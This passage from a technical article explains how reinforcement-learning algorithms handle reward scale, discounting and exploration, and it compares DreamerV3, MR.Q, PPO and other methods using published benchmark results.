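$$J(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl[-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) - \alpha\bar{\mathcal{H}}\bigr]$$

where $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$ is the target entropy. The slope of this expression is the policy's current entropy minus the target. A fixed temperature would be hard to choose even for one task, because the rewards an agent collects grow as it improves. But the target entropy is itself a number that somebody has to pick.

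Large rewards cause a separate problem for the critic. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) shows that doubling the numbers a network has to predict quadruples the updates to its lower layers, because the errors and the top-layer weights that carry them back both double. A learning rate that suits rewards of about 1 can therefore be far too high for rewards of about 1,000.

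Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested A2C, an older relative of PPO that has no clip, on toy problems. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1, A2C scored 0.002 when the rewards were multiplied by 1,000 and nothing else was changed. Normalising the critic's targets raised the score to 0.996. With very small rewards, A2C scored near zero with or without normalisation. The paper is a single-author preprint.

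### Clipping the rewards

One Atari game may award single points and another thousands, so an algorithm that plays both has to handle very different reward scales. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced DQN, an off-policy algorithm that trains a network to estimate $Q$ and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. To use the same learning rate on seven games, DQN's developers replaced every positive reward with +1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. Because Atari scores are whole numbers, this is the same as clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1.

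Clipping changes the objective from the total score to the number of times the agent scores. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet far less, but after clipping each is worth 1, so two pellets are worth more than one ghost. Applying the same clip to Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot would shrink the penalty for running the battery flat and needing rescue from −3 to −1. A rescue would then cancel out the reward for one can instead of three, and the best policy might change.

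Reward clipping worked well in Atari partly by luck. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) observes that collecting many rewards regardless of their size happens to suit the design of many Atari games. Clipping therefore encodes knowledge about Atari, even though the same line of code applies to every game.

Van Hasselt and colleagues set out to remove it with a method called PopArt. It tracks a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the critic's targets, and trains the network on the normalised target

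$$\tilde Y = \frac{Y-\mu}{\sigma}$$

To recover a value in the original units, the program multiplies the network's output by $\sigma$ and adds $\mu$. The difficulty is that every change to $\mu$ or $\sigma$ would alter the predictions for all states at once, including those that were already correct. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ of the network's last layer at the same moment:

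$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,w,\qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma b+\mu-\mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}$$

Suppose the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 1 and the network predicts 10 for some state. Larger rewards then raise the mean to 100 and the standard deviation to 50. The adjusted last layer outputs −1.8 for that state, so the prediction is still 50 × (−1.8) + 100 = 10.

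Van Hasselt and colleagues compared the size of the gradients across 57 Atari games. With neither clipping nor PopArt, the typical gradient varied between games by more than six orders of magnitude, so no single learning rate could suit them all. With clipping the range was almost four orders of magnitude, and with PopArt it was less than two. Overall performance was about the same with PopArt as with clipping. The agent did at least as well with PopArt on 32 of the 57 games, and the median difference was 0.4% in PopArt's favour.

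The behaviour changed more than one would expect from those figures. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent trained with true rewards learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the mothership, which brings many points and advances the game to the next level. The agent trained with clipped rewards ignored the mothership, shot at everything that moved, and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to short-sightedness, since both agents gave almost no weight to rewards more than a dozen or so seconds ahead. Clipping the rewards had therefore helped compensate for an unsuitable discount factor.

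PopArt's statistics also show how much the adjustment differs between games when rewards are not clipped. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), the learned mean exceeded 2,500 in the game Crazy Climber but never passed 15 in Bowling. Agents trained on unclipped rewards without PopArt learned nothing on at least half of the games.

### DreamerV3's remedies

Another approach is to compress large numbers instead of normalising them. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) applied a squashing function to the values the network learns. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this became the dominant way to handle unclipped rewards in Atari.

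*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, which takes compression further and is designed to run on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. DreamerV3 learns a world model, which predicts what the environment will do next, and trains its policy on sequences generated by that model. The world model has to predict observations and rewards, and the critic has to predict returns, though nobody knows in advance how large these values will be.

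**Symlog.** The first remedy is a logarithm that also accepts zero and negative numbers, together with its inverse:

$$\operatorname{symlog}(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1),\qquad \operatorname{symexp}(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)\bigl(e^{|x|}-1\bigr)$$

The symlog function maps 1,000 to 6.9, −1,000 to −6.9 and a million to 13.8, and barely changes numbers close to zero. Unlike PopArt's statistics, the function stays the same throughout training, so the network has a fixed target. DreamerV3 uses it for observations given as lists of numbers, such as joint readings.

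**Two-hot prediction.** Symlog alone gives bad predictions when the outcome is random. If a state leads to a return of 0 or 1,000 with equal chance, its value is 500. A network that minimises the squared error on the symlog scale learns the average of 0 and 6.9, which converts back to about 31.

DreamerV3 therefore predicts rewards and returns as probabilities over a row of fixed markers $b_i$, which it spaces exponentially from about −485 million to 485 million. Its prediction is the average of the markers, weighted by those probabilities. For training, it splits each target between the two nearest markers. With markers at 0, 10 and 100, a target of 37 becomes a weight of 0.7 on 10 and 0.3 on 100, because 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 37. If $w_i(y)$ are the weights for target $y$ and $p_i$ the predicted probabilities, the loss is

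$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i w_i(y)\log p_i$$

The slope of this loss with respect to the network's raw output for marker $i$ is $p_i - w_i(y)$, which always lies between −1 and 1. A return of 100,000 therefore produces no larger a slope than a return of 1. Because the averaging takes place in the original units, the prediction for the random state is 500.

**Return range.** The third remedy concerns the policy, which, like SAC's, earns a bonus for entropy. DreamerV3 keeps the weight of that bonus fixed at 0.0003 on every task and rescales the returns instead. It measures the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, smooths it over time, and divides by it, but never by less than 1:

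$$S = \operatorname{EMA}\bigl(\operatorname{Per}(R,95)-\operatorname{Per}(R,5)\bigr),\qquad \text{weight of an action} = \frac{R-V(s)}{\max(1,S)}$$

Here EMA is a moving average that changes slowly, and Per is a percentile. Using percentiles keeps a few episodes with extreme returns from determining the scale. If most returns fall between 0 and 500, an action whose return is 50 higher than expected gets a weight of 0.1.

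The floor of 1 is for tasks where the agent has not yet found any reward. The returns it predicts are then close to zero and differ only through errors in the critic, perhaps by 0.02. Dividing by 0.02 would magnify those errors fiftyfold, and they would outweigh the entropy bonus when the agent most needs to explore. Hafner and colleagues make this objection to dividing by the standard deviation of rewards or returns. They also considered a fixed entropy target, as in SAC, and judged it robust but slow to explore when rewards are sparse.

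The floor brings back a little of the dependence on reward scale that the other remedies removed. If a designer rewards success with 0.001 instead of 1, the returns stay below the floor, so nothing scales them up, and the entropy bonus becomes large relative to the reward. DreamerV3's settings assume that the rewards that matter have a size of about 1 or more.

### The discount factor

The discount factor is part of the task's definition, but in practice people tend to set it along with the learning rate and often leave it at 0.99. A reward 1,000 steps away then keeps about 0.00004 of its value. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, it keeps about 0.05, more than a thousand times as much.

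Such a difference can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 1 after 10 steps or a reward of 10 after 500 steps, but not both. With a discount factor of 0.99, the near reward is worth 0.90 and the far one 0.07. With a discount factor of 0.997, the near reward is worth 0.97 and the far one 2.2.

Real tasks do have gaps this long. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, several hundred steps may separate one reward from the next, which is one reason *Observe and Look Further* lengthened its agent's planning horizon about tenfold. However, a discount factor close to 1 has drawbacks on every task. The return includes the effects of many more later actions, which adds noise. It also makes values larger. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 100 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 333 at 0.997, so changing the discount factor brings back the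 problem of scale.

The right number also depends on how long a step lasts. 1,000 steps take 100 seconds for a robot that acts 10 times a second, but only 10 seconds for one that acts 100 times a second. Speeding up a robot's controller without changing the discount factor therefore makes the agent more short-sighted.

### Exploration when reward is rare

An algorithm that learns from reward has to find some first. Suppose a lock takes a sequence of 20 moves, each either left or right, and only the sequence that opens it earns a reward of 1, while all others earn 0. An agent that moves at random opens it with probability $(1/2)^{20}$, or about once in a million episodes. Until it does, every return is 0, every policy gradient estimate without a baseline is 0, and 19 correct moves earn the same reward as none. With 30 moves, the first success takes about a billion episodes on average.

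The standard algorithms explore by acting partly at random. DQN at first chooses all its actions at random, and its developers lowered the random share to 10% over the first million frames. SAC and DreamerV3 reward entropy in the choice of actions. This is enough when random behaviour occasionally earns a reward, as it does in Pong or for a robot that gets credit for any forward motion. In a combination-lock task, a designer can create such a situation by rewarding each correct move, which is a form of reward shaping, but the designer then has to know the code.

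Luo tested several algorithms on DeepSea, a grid game in which the reward lies at the end of a long run of correct moves. A2C and DQN each solved it at depth 12 in 11 of 15 runs, while PPO solved it in most runs only up to depth 8. No algorithm was reliable beyond depth 12. With an entropy bonus added, the best of them reached only depth 10.

In a separate test at depth 14, A2C found the reward in 12 of 15 runs, but its success rate was zero by the end of training. It succeeded by chance in only a few of 12,000 episodes, which was not enough for it to learn from.

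### The no-free-lunch theorem

Results known as no-free-lunch theorems imply that even a better algorithm would still need assumptions about its tasks, if "tasks" means all possible tasks with equal weight.

If a lock has four possible two-move codes, all equally likely, a program that never repeats a code needs 2.5 attempts on average to open it. This is true whether the program tries the codes in alphabetical order, in reverse, or in an order recommended by a sophisticated theory. Any order that finds some codes sooner finds others later by the same amount.

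*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves a version for algorithms that learn to label examples. If every way of labelling the examples is equally likely, then the expected error rate on unseen examples is

$$\frac{|Y|-1}{|Y|}$$

for every algorithm, where $|Y|$ is the number of possible labels. With two labels that is 50%, the same as guessing. For each rule that fits the training data and assigns one label to a new example, there is another that fits equally well and assigns the other label, so the training data carries no information about the rest.

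The usual reply is that real tasks are not a uniform sample of all possible tasks. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption of uniform sampling absurd for any real situation. Almost all possible tasks are patternless, whereas in physical tasks nearby states tend to have similar values and the same action tends to have similar effects from one day to the next. If simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones, an algorithm that favours simple patterns does better than guessing.

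Another version of the theorem doesn't assume that all tasks are equally likely. It proves that for every learner, there is some task on which it does badly and another learner succeeds. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that such a task doesn't matter if it never comes up, and that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, which neural networks are well suited to exploit.

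The reply convincingly shows that one algorithm can be good at the tasks people actually have, but the algorithm does this by making assumptions that match those tasks. The reply also leaves out some real tasks. People choose passwords and lock codes to have no pattern, so the theorem applies in full to guessing them. The *Treatise* concedes a deeper problem as well. The main reason to expect structure in future tasks is that past tasks had it, and that argument is circular.

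Researchers have often fitted their assumptions to a single benchmark. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) compares the published settings of Rainbow, a descendant of DQN used for Atari games, with those of TD3, a close relative of SAC used for simulated robots. Both have a discount factor of 0.99 and a buffer of a million records, but TD3's learning rate is 16 times Rainbow's, and it starts with 1,000 random steps rather than Rainbow's 20,000.

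### What PPO's code adds

Some of these assumptions are in the program but not in the equations. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues examined the standard code for PPO and found nine additions that the original paper barely described or left out. One divides each new reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of past rewards. Others clip the scaled rewards, normalise and clip the observations, set the network's initial weights in a particular way, or lower the learning rate during training, which the code did only on some tasks.

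PPO's predecessor, TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), lacked these additions. It limits each policy change with an explicit constraint, which takes more computation than PPO's clip. To separate the effect of the clip from the effect of the code, Engstrom and colleagues trained both algorithms with and without the additions on three simulated walking tasks, with at least 80 agents for each average:

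| Average reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

As people normally used the algorithms, PPO had the additions and TRPO did not, and PPO led by 501 on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. When neither had the additions, PPO trailed by 56 on Walker2d and led by about 90 to 100 on the other two. When both had them, PPO led by 242 on Walker2d and 47 on Hopper but trailed by 224 on Humanoid. Most of PPO's apparent advantage therefore came from the additions. A further test of some of the additions found that reward scaling, the initial weights and the falling learning rate each made a substantial difference.

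Engstrom and colleagues also removed the clip and kept the additions, choosing the best combination for each task. This version beat plain clipped PPO on all three tasks and slightly exceeded full PPO on Humanoid. That seems to contradict the tests by PPO's inventors, in which removing the clip was disastrous. Tuning probably explains the difference, because the learning rates they chose for the unclipped version were five to eight times smaller than those for full PPO, and smaller steps can have much of the same effect as the clip. All three tasks are simulated walkers, so the relative importance of the clip and the additions might differ on other kinds of tasks.

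### Choices made before training

Other task knowledge enters before the algorithm receives its first number, when somebody turns a real problem into states, actions, rewards and episodes.

**Observations.** DQN's preprocessing converted the Atari screen to grey, shrank it, and cropped it to a square that roughly covers the playing area. The network received the last four frames because a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, which would break the Markov assumption. Four frames would still not be enough in a game where something important happened ten seconds ago.

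**Action repeat.** DQN chose an action on every fourth frame and repeated it in between, which let it play about four times as many games with the same computation. In Space Invaders, the lasers blink and were invisible at every fourth frame, so the developers used every third frame instead. This was the only setting that differed between the seven games, and the developers could choose it only because they had looked at the game and knew that lasers matter.

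**Resets.** Most training assumes that something returns the environment to a starting state after each episode. A simulator does this instantly, but a physical robot needs a person or a machine to do it. Luo compared algorithms on Catch, a game about catching a ball with a paddle, in a version where play never stops. DQN scored 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and A2C scored 0.006, although it had played the ordinary version almost perfectly.

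**Episode ends.** Even when the environment resets, the algorithm depends on a signal that the episode has ended. When Luo kept the resets in ordinary Catch but hid this signal from A2C, A2C's score fell from 0.996 to 0.0007. An artificial signal every 29 steps restored the score to 0.992.

The termination signal also affects which behavior the agent learns, because both PPO and SAC assign a value of 0 to everything after termination. For example, a designer might give a walking robot a reward of −1 for every step it takes to reach a distant target, and end the episode if it falls. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking for a very long time gives a return of nearly −100, while falling at once gives −1. Unless the reward for reaching the target makes up the difference, the best policy is to fall. If the reward is instead +1 per step, the same termination rule encourages the robot to stay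 upright. If an episode stops only because it reaches a time limit, treating that as termination trains the critic to predict no future reward for a robot that is still walking well.

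## How far one algorithm with one group of settings has got

An algorithm's settings can reflect knowledge of a particular task, so a fair test of generality uses the same settings on many different tasks. DQN's developers did this with seven Atari games in 2013, changing one setting for Space Invaders, and with 49 in 2015. But Atari games all share a small screen, a joystick and a score that serves as the reward.

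Researchers designed DDPG (an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions) around robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and AlphaGo around Go. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that applying such an algorithm to another kind of task often required new engineering and tuning.

Teams have applied PPO to a wider range of tasks than any of these algorithms, including the video game Dota 2, drone racing and language models. These successes show that its update rule works on diverse tasks, but they don't test whether one group of settings would work on all of them, because each came from a separate project. In *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues (2024) write that teams on such projects tend to pick one important task and put substantial effort into representing its states and actions in a form that suits existing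 algorithms.

### How DreamerV3 learns from its own predictions

DreamerV3, published as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature* in 2025, is an attempt to remove the need to tune settings for each task. It trains three neural networks at the same time: a world model, a critic and an actor.

The world model turns each observation $x_t$ into a compact code $z_t$, and keeps a memory $h_t$ of what has happened so far:

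$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}),\qquad z_t \sim q(z \mid h_t, x_t),\qquad \hat z_t \sim p(z \mid h_t)$$

The code $z_t$ depends on the current observation, and $\hat z_t$ is a prediction of that code from the memory alone. The model also uses the memory and the code to predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the observation.

Training makes the predicted code and the actual code more alike. Once the predictions are good, the model can run without the environment. It takes an action, predicts the next code, updates its memory with that prediction, and repeats. For a walking robot, this produces a sequence of predicted body positions and rewards.

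Hafner and colleagues train the world model to lower

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \max\bigl(1, \mathrm{KL}[\operatorname{sg}(q)\,\|\,p]\bigr) + 0.1\,\max\bigl(1, \mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,\operatorname{sg}(p)]\bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ measures errors in the predicted observation, reward and continuation. KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and sg marks the distribution that a term leaves unchanged. The middle term therefore moves the guess towards the code, while the last term makes the codes easier to predict by moving them towards the guess, at a tenth of the strength.

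A model could make prediction trivial by giving every observation the same code. Having to reconstruct the observation discourages this, as does the floor of 1 on each KL term, which switches off the term once the mismatch is small.

Earlier world models needed a different weight on the last term for different kinds of images. A 3D scene has a lot of detail that doesn't matter for control, so a strong push towards simple codes helps. In a game like Pong, the ball is only a few pixels, and the same push could erase it. With the floor and a small weight, Hafner and colleagues could use the same numbers for both kinds of image.

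The actor learns entirely from imagined sequences, and the critic learns mostly from them. Each sequence starts from a situation in the replay buffer and runs for 15 steps. The critic's estimate at the end is used in place of all later rewards, so a reward 200 steps away can influence the actor only through the critic. Training makes an action more likely if its imagined return was higher than the critic's estimate, using the REINFORCE gradient for every type of action. In the real environment, the program samples each action from the actor without planning ahead.

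### DreamerV3's results

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on eight benchmarks, comparing it with PPO and with algorithms that other researchers had designed or tuned for each benchmark. PPO's configuration matters because a badly configured baseline would make any algorithm look general. The team tuned PPO's batch size, learning rate and entropy bonus, and used one group of settings chosen to do well across all the benchmarks. On ProcGen, a group of games with randomly generated levels, this version scored 42.8, slightly above the 41.2 that PPO's own developers got with a highly tuned version.

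| Benchmark | Tasks | Score shown | PPO | Best specialised rival shown | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 200 million frames | 57 | median, human = 100 | 180 | 693 (MuZero) | 830 |
| Atari, 400,000 frames | 26 | mean, human = 100 | 11 | 105 (IRIS) | 125 |
| ProcGen | 16 | normalised mean | 43 | 65 (PPG) | 66 |
| DMLab, 3D mazes and puzzles | 30 | mean, capped at human = 100 | 36 | 66 (IMPALA, ten times the data) | 71 |
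| Robot control from joint readings | 18 | mean out of 1,000 | 215 | 733 (D4PG) | 754 |
| Robot control from images | 20 | mean out of 1,000 | 206 | 705 (DrQ-v2) | 786 |
| BSuite, small diagnostic problems | 23 | mean out of 100 | 49 | 60 (Boot DQN) | 66 |

The eighth benchmark is Minecraft. DreamerV3 beat the fixed-settings PPO by a wide margin on every benchmark. Its lead over the specialised algorithms was large on the full Atari benchmark but small elsewhere. The ProcGen result is effectively a tie, since the team had the resources for only one run per game. On the short Atari benchmark, the EfficientZero algorithm scored 190, but Hafner and colleagues left it out of the main comparison because it changed the environment, for example by resetting levels early.

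Despite these averages, DreamerV3 clearly lost on some tasks. In the ProcGen game Miner, it scored 5.7 and PPO scored 13.0. Its world model also did not help it find the reward in DeepSea, the grid game where the reward lies at the end of a long run of correct moves. DreamerV3 scored 0 there, as did PPO and ordinary DQN, while Boot DQN, a version of DQN built to explore, scored a perfect 1.

The settings were also only partly fixed. The learning rate, discount factor and loss weights stayed the same throughout, but the model had 12 million parameters on the robot benchmarks and 200 million elsewhere. Hafner and colleagues also chose the replay ratio (the number of recorded steps the program trains on for each new step it collects) to fit each benchmark's data budget, and it ranged from 32 to 1,024.

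Model size and replay ratio are arguably choices about computing power, not about the task. In tests with six model sizes on two tasks, larger models scored higher and needed less data, and higher replay ratios helped too. On the robot benchmarks, the small model did as well as the large one. Someone with enough computing power could probably leave both settings high, though nobody ran the whole comparison that way.

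### Diamonds in Minecraft

The Minecraft result is the best evidence that DreamerV3's settings work on a task they were not tuned for. Each run took about nine days on one graphics processor, which made extensive tuning impractical, so the team used the default settings.

The Minecraft task is to obtain a diamond in a randomly generated world. An episode lasts until the player dies or 30 minutes pass, and experienced humans need about 20 minutes. A player has to collect wood, craft a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, craft a stone pickaxe to mine iron, smelt the iron, and craft an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond during 100 million steps of training. None of the PPO, Rainbow or IMPALA agents did, although Rainbow and IMPALA had been tuned for this task.

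DreamerV3 found diamonds during training, but not reliably. At the end of training, it obtained a diamond in 0.4% of episodes. Each of twelve milestones was worth 1, and DreamerV3's average return was 9.1, compared with 7.1 for IMPALA and 5.1 for PPO. So in a typical episode, it got as far as mining iron ore and building a furnace.

An earlier system, VPT, had obtained diamonds in Minecraft by imitating human players and then training further with reinforcement learning, using 720 graphics processors for nine days. DreamerV3 used no human play, but its task was easier in some respects. VPT used keyboard and mouse actions, whereas DreamerV3 could craft an item with a single action and played in a version where blocks broke faster than in the normal game.

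The team also had to fix a problem in the environment that tuning the learning rate could not have solved. The original version ended the episode when the player broke a block of diamond ore, sometimes before the diamond reached the player's inventory, so many successful episodes ended without the reward. The developers discovered this by playing the game themselves.

### What the world model contributes

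Hafner and colleagues tested which parts of DreamerV3 matter by removing them one at a time on 14 varied tasks. Every technique helped on average. The world model's KL terms mattered most, followed by return normalisation and the two-hot predictions of rewards and returns. Each technique was critical on some tasks and made little difference on others, so a team that tested on only one benchmark might well have discarded a technique needed for another.

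Another test varied which prediction errors shaped the world model's codes. One version used only errors in predicting rewards and values, and another used only errors in predicting observations. Performance depended mostly on the observations. That makes sense when rewards are rare. A Minecraft agent, for example, may go thousands of steps without a reward, but every step produces a new image to predict.

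### MR.Q: the model's training without the model

In 2025, Fujimoto and colleagues hypothesized that a world model helps because of the representation it forces a network to learn, and that imagined sequences and planning may be unnecessary. Their algorithm, MR.Q, is off-policy and has an actor and two critics, much like SAC. An encoder first turns the state and action into a list of numbers $z$, called an embedding, for the actor and critics to use. The encoder learns by predicting the reward, the next embedding and whether the episode ends, up to five steps ahead.

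The mathematical motivation is short. Suppose that the expected reward and the next embedding are both linear functions of $z$, with weights $w_r$ and $W_p$. Then the value is linear in $z$ as well:

$$Q(s,a) = z^\top\bigl(w_r + \gamma W_p w_r + \gamma^2 W_p^2 w_r + \cdots\bigr)$$

For example, suppose the embedding $z$ is a single number, the reward is $2z$, and the next embedding is $z/2$. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value is $2z(1 + 0.45 + 0.45^2 + \cdots)$, or about $3.6z$. An embedding that makes the next step easy to predict therefore makes the long-run value easy to predict. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in the linear case, the error in the value is at most proportional to the errors in these one-step predictions. The bound includes a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at MR.Q's discount factor of 0.99, so small prediction errors can add up to a large error in the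 value.

This theory guided MR.Q's design, but the working algorithm departs from it in two ways, so the evidence that it works is experimental. MR.Q predicts an embedding of the next state alone, because an embedding of the next state and action would depend on the policy, which keeps changing. Its critics are also non-linear networks. When the team made them linear, performance collapsed on every benchmark.

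The team tested MR.Q in 118 environments with one group of settings, running it ten times for each result. They compared it with DreamerV3, PPO and TD-MPC2. Like DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 is a general algorithm with a world model, and it also plans a few steps ahead. Each of the other algorithms used its developers' recommended settings or the defaults of a standard software library.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Score shown | MR.Q | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | PPO | Best specialised rival |
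|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym walking robots | 5 | mean, TD3 = 1 | 1.46 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 0.45 | 1.57 (TD7) |
| DM Control from joint readings | 28 | mean out of 1,000 | 835 | 530 | 783 | 254 | 566 (TD7) |
| DM Control from images | 28 | mean out of 1,000 | 602 | 463 | 492 | 110 | 510 (DrQ-v2) |
| Atari, 10 million frames | 57 | median, human = 1 | 0.96 | 1.25 | not tested | 0.01 | 0.40 (Rainbow) |

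MR.Q came first on both versions of DM Control and second on the other two benchmarks. DreamerV3 beat it on Atari with 40 times as many parameters. MR.Q trains and runs faster than the two algorithms with world models because it doesn't plan or generate imagined experience.

Without its predictive training, MR.Q scored 0.56 points lower on the Gym scale and 0.78 lower in a shorter Atari test, but only about 70 points out of 1,000 lower on DM Control from images. Together with the tests on DreamerV3, this is good evidence that learning to predict the environment helps an algorithm learn diverse tasks. The results don't rule out a benefit from planning, and Fujimoto and colleagues point to Go as a setting where search may still be needed.

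Success carried over surprisingly poorly between benchmarks. TD7, a descendant of TD3, came first on the Gym robots but a distant third on DM Control with joint readings as input, although both benchmarks use bodies modeled in the same physics simulator. DreamerV3 came first on Atari but learned almost nothing on DM Control's seven Dog and Humanoid tasks. With joint readings as input, it scored between 0 and 22 out of 1,000 on each, while MR.Q scored 967 for making the dog stand and 662 for making the humanoid walk.

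### Why DreamerV3 looks different in the two papers

Hafner and colleagues report the best results on robot control of any algorithm they compared. In the tests by Fujimoto and colleagues, DreamerV3 comes fourth out of five on both versions of DM Control. Most of the disagreement on joint readings comes from the choice of tasks. Hafner and colleagues used 18, and Fujimoto and colleagues used the same 18 plus ten others, mainly dogs, humanoids and four-legged robots. Averaging the published scores separately for the two groups gives:

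| Average score out of 1,000 | 18 shared tasks | 10 further tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, original paper | 754 | not tested |
| DreamerV3, rerun for the MR.Q paper | 758 | 120 |
| TD-MPC2 | 895 | 582 |
| MR.Q | 869 | 776 |

DreamerV3 scores about the same on the 18 shared tasks in both papers, although it had twice as much experience to learn from in the rerun. Including the other ten tasks lowers its average to 530 and puts MR.Q ahead of TD-MPC2, which leads on the shared 18. Fujimoto and colleagues took every standard task that either the TD-MPC2 or the DreamerV3 team had used, rather than choosing tasks that favoured MR.Q.

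The choice of algorithms for comparison also matters. For tasks with joint readings as input, the original paper compared DreamerV3 with DDPG, D4PG and DMPO, but not TD-MPC2. DreamerV3 beat the best of those three by only 21 points.

The choice of tasks explains less on images. DreamerV3 averages 786 in the original paper and 639 in the rerun on the 20 image tasks that both papers include, with the same amount of experience. DrQ-v2 averages 705 on these tasks in both papers, so the scoring seems comparable. Fujimoto and colleagues say they ran the published code with small changes to match their evaluation procedure, which may or may not explain the difference. With the original figure, MR.Q's lead over DreamerV3 on these tasks shrinks from 178 points to 31.

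Another reason for caution about the rerun is that it scored 130 on making a four-legged robot run from joint readings, whereas the original paper reports 617 for the same task from images, which should be harder. The near-zero scores on dogs and humanoids are probably too low to be explained by a small difference in setup, but they come from one research group's runs with a limited amount of data.

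The data budget affects PPO even more. On Atari, its median score is 1% of human performance in one paper and 180% in the other, which used 20 times as many frames and better-chosen settings. PPO discards its data after a few passes, so it scores much lower on benchmarks with a small data budget.

### How much the settings still matter

Experiments with MR.Q show that settings chosen by testing on one benchmark alone can lower scores on another. When Fujimoto and colleagues replaced its two-hot reward prediction with an ordinary squared error, the score rose by 0.10 on Gym's walking robots and fell by 0.79 on Atari. Predicting one step ahead instead of five raised the Gym score by 0.07 and lowered the Atari score by 0.33.

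*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* is the largest study of settings. A team from the University of Washington and Microsoft trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million hours of GPU time. The study covers offline learning, where an algorithm learns only from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. Some of the algorithms use rewards and others only imitate the behaviour. The study did not test PPO or SAC, so its findings apply to them only by analogy.

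For 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, the team compared how much results varied between settings with how much they varied between repeated runs with the same settings. Results varied more between settings in 92% of the combinations, or in 83% after the team removed outliers. Among the best quarter of settings, however, results varied about as little between settings as between repeated runs. Bad settings hurt results, but an engineer doesn't need to find the best ones. On the continuous-control datasets, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 of about 200 tuning attempts.

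For most of the algorithms, one to three settings accounted for most of the sensitivity, but these settings often differed between datasets. ACT, an imitation method that predicts several actions at once, was most sensitive to its learning rate overall, but on some kitchen, humanoid and maze datasets the number of actions it predicted at once mattered more. Starting from default settings taken from other datasets therefore reduces the amount of tuning, but some is still needed.

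Tuning also changed which algorithm came out ahead. With its published settings, IQL did worse than another algorithm, BCQ, across 49 datasets, but after tuning it did better. The ranking depended on the choice of datasets too. When the team drew 10 of the 57 continuous-control datasets at random, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first in about 25% of draws, and in 15% when they drew 20. The reversal between TD-MPC2 and MR.Q is therefore not unusual, and a small lead on a benchmark of 20 tasks is weak evidence that one algorithm is more general than another.

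Kong, Yang and colleagues (2026) did include PPO and SAC in a smaller study, *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters*. They trained 9,600 models on four simulated robot tasks in one physics simulator and tested them in another. They then measured the gap between the scores in the two simulators and estimated how much each setting contributed to it. For PPO, the learning rate had the most influence on the gap, and higher discount factors widened it.

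This measure can mislead, because a robot that falls over at once in both simulators has a gap of nearly zero and so appears to transfer perfectly. Each model trained for only 100,000 steps, and some settings may have narrowed the gap by preventing the robot from learning much. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that settings affect transfer than it does about which values to choose.

### What the tests establish

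It is well established that one update rule can learn many kinds of task when tuned for each. PPO, for example, has worked on team video games, racing drones and language models. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that MR.Q has no comparable record outside standard benchmarks and that no single study could provide one.

With one group of settings each, DreamerV3 and MR.Q learn to do most tasks well across a large range of games and simulated robots, and they often beat algorithms built for a single benchmark. But they don't match the best algorithm on every task, and they sometimes fail outright. DreamerV3 fails on DeepSea, and MR.Q scored 50 points in Montezuma's Revenge, where a human scores about 4,750. Fujimoto and colleagues say that MR.Q is not equipped for tasks that are hard to explore or that require memory. They also chose its design to perform well across these benchmarks, so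 its scores may overstate how well the same settings would work on new tasks.

DreamerV3 and MR.Q train a new network for each task, so neither result shows that one network can do many tasks. TD-MPC2's developers did train a single network for many tasks. Gato, a 2022 system, also used one network for many tasks, but it needed large collections of expert demonstrations to learn from. Hafner and colleagues list a single world model for many domains as a goal for future research.

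### The rewards came with the benchmarks

Every environment in these tests came with a reward that people had already written. Atari games have a score. The designers of DM Control wrote a reward for each task and capped the total at 1,000 per episode, which also removes much of the difficulty of handling different reward scales.

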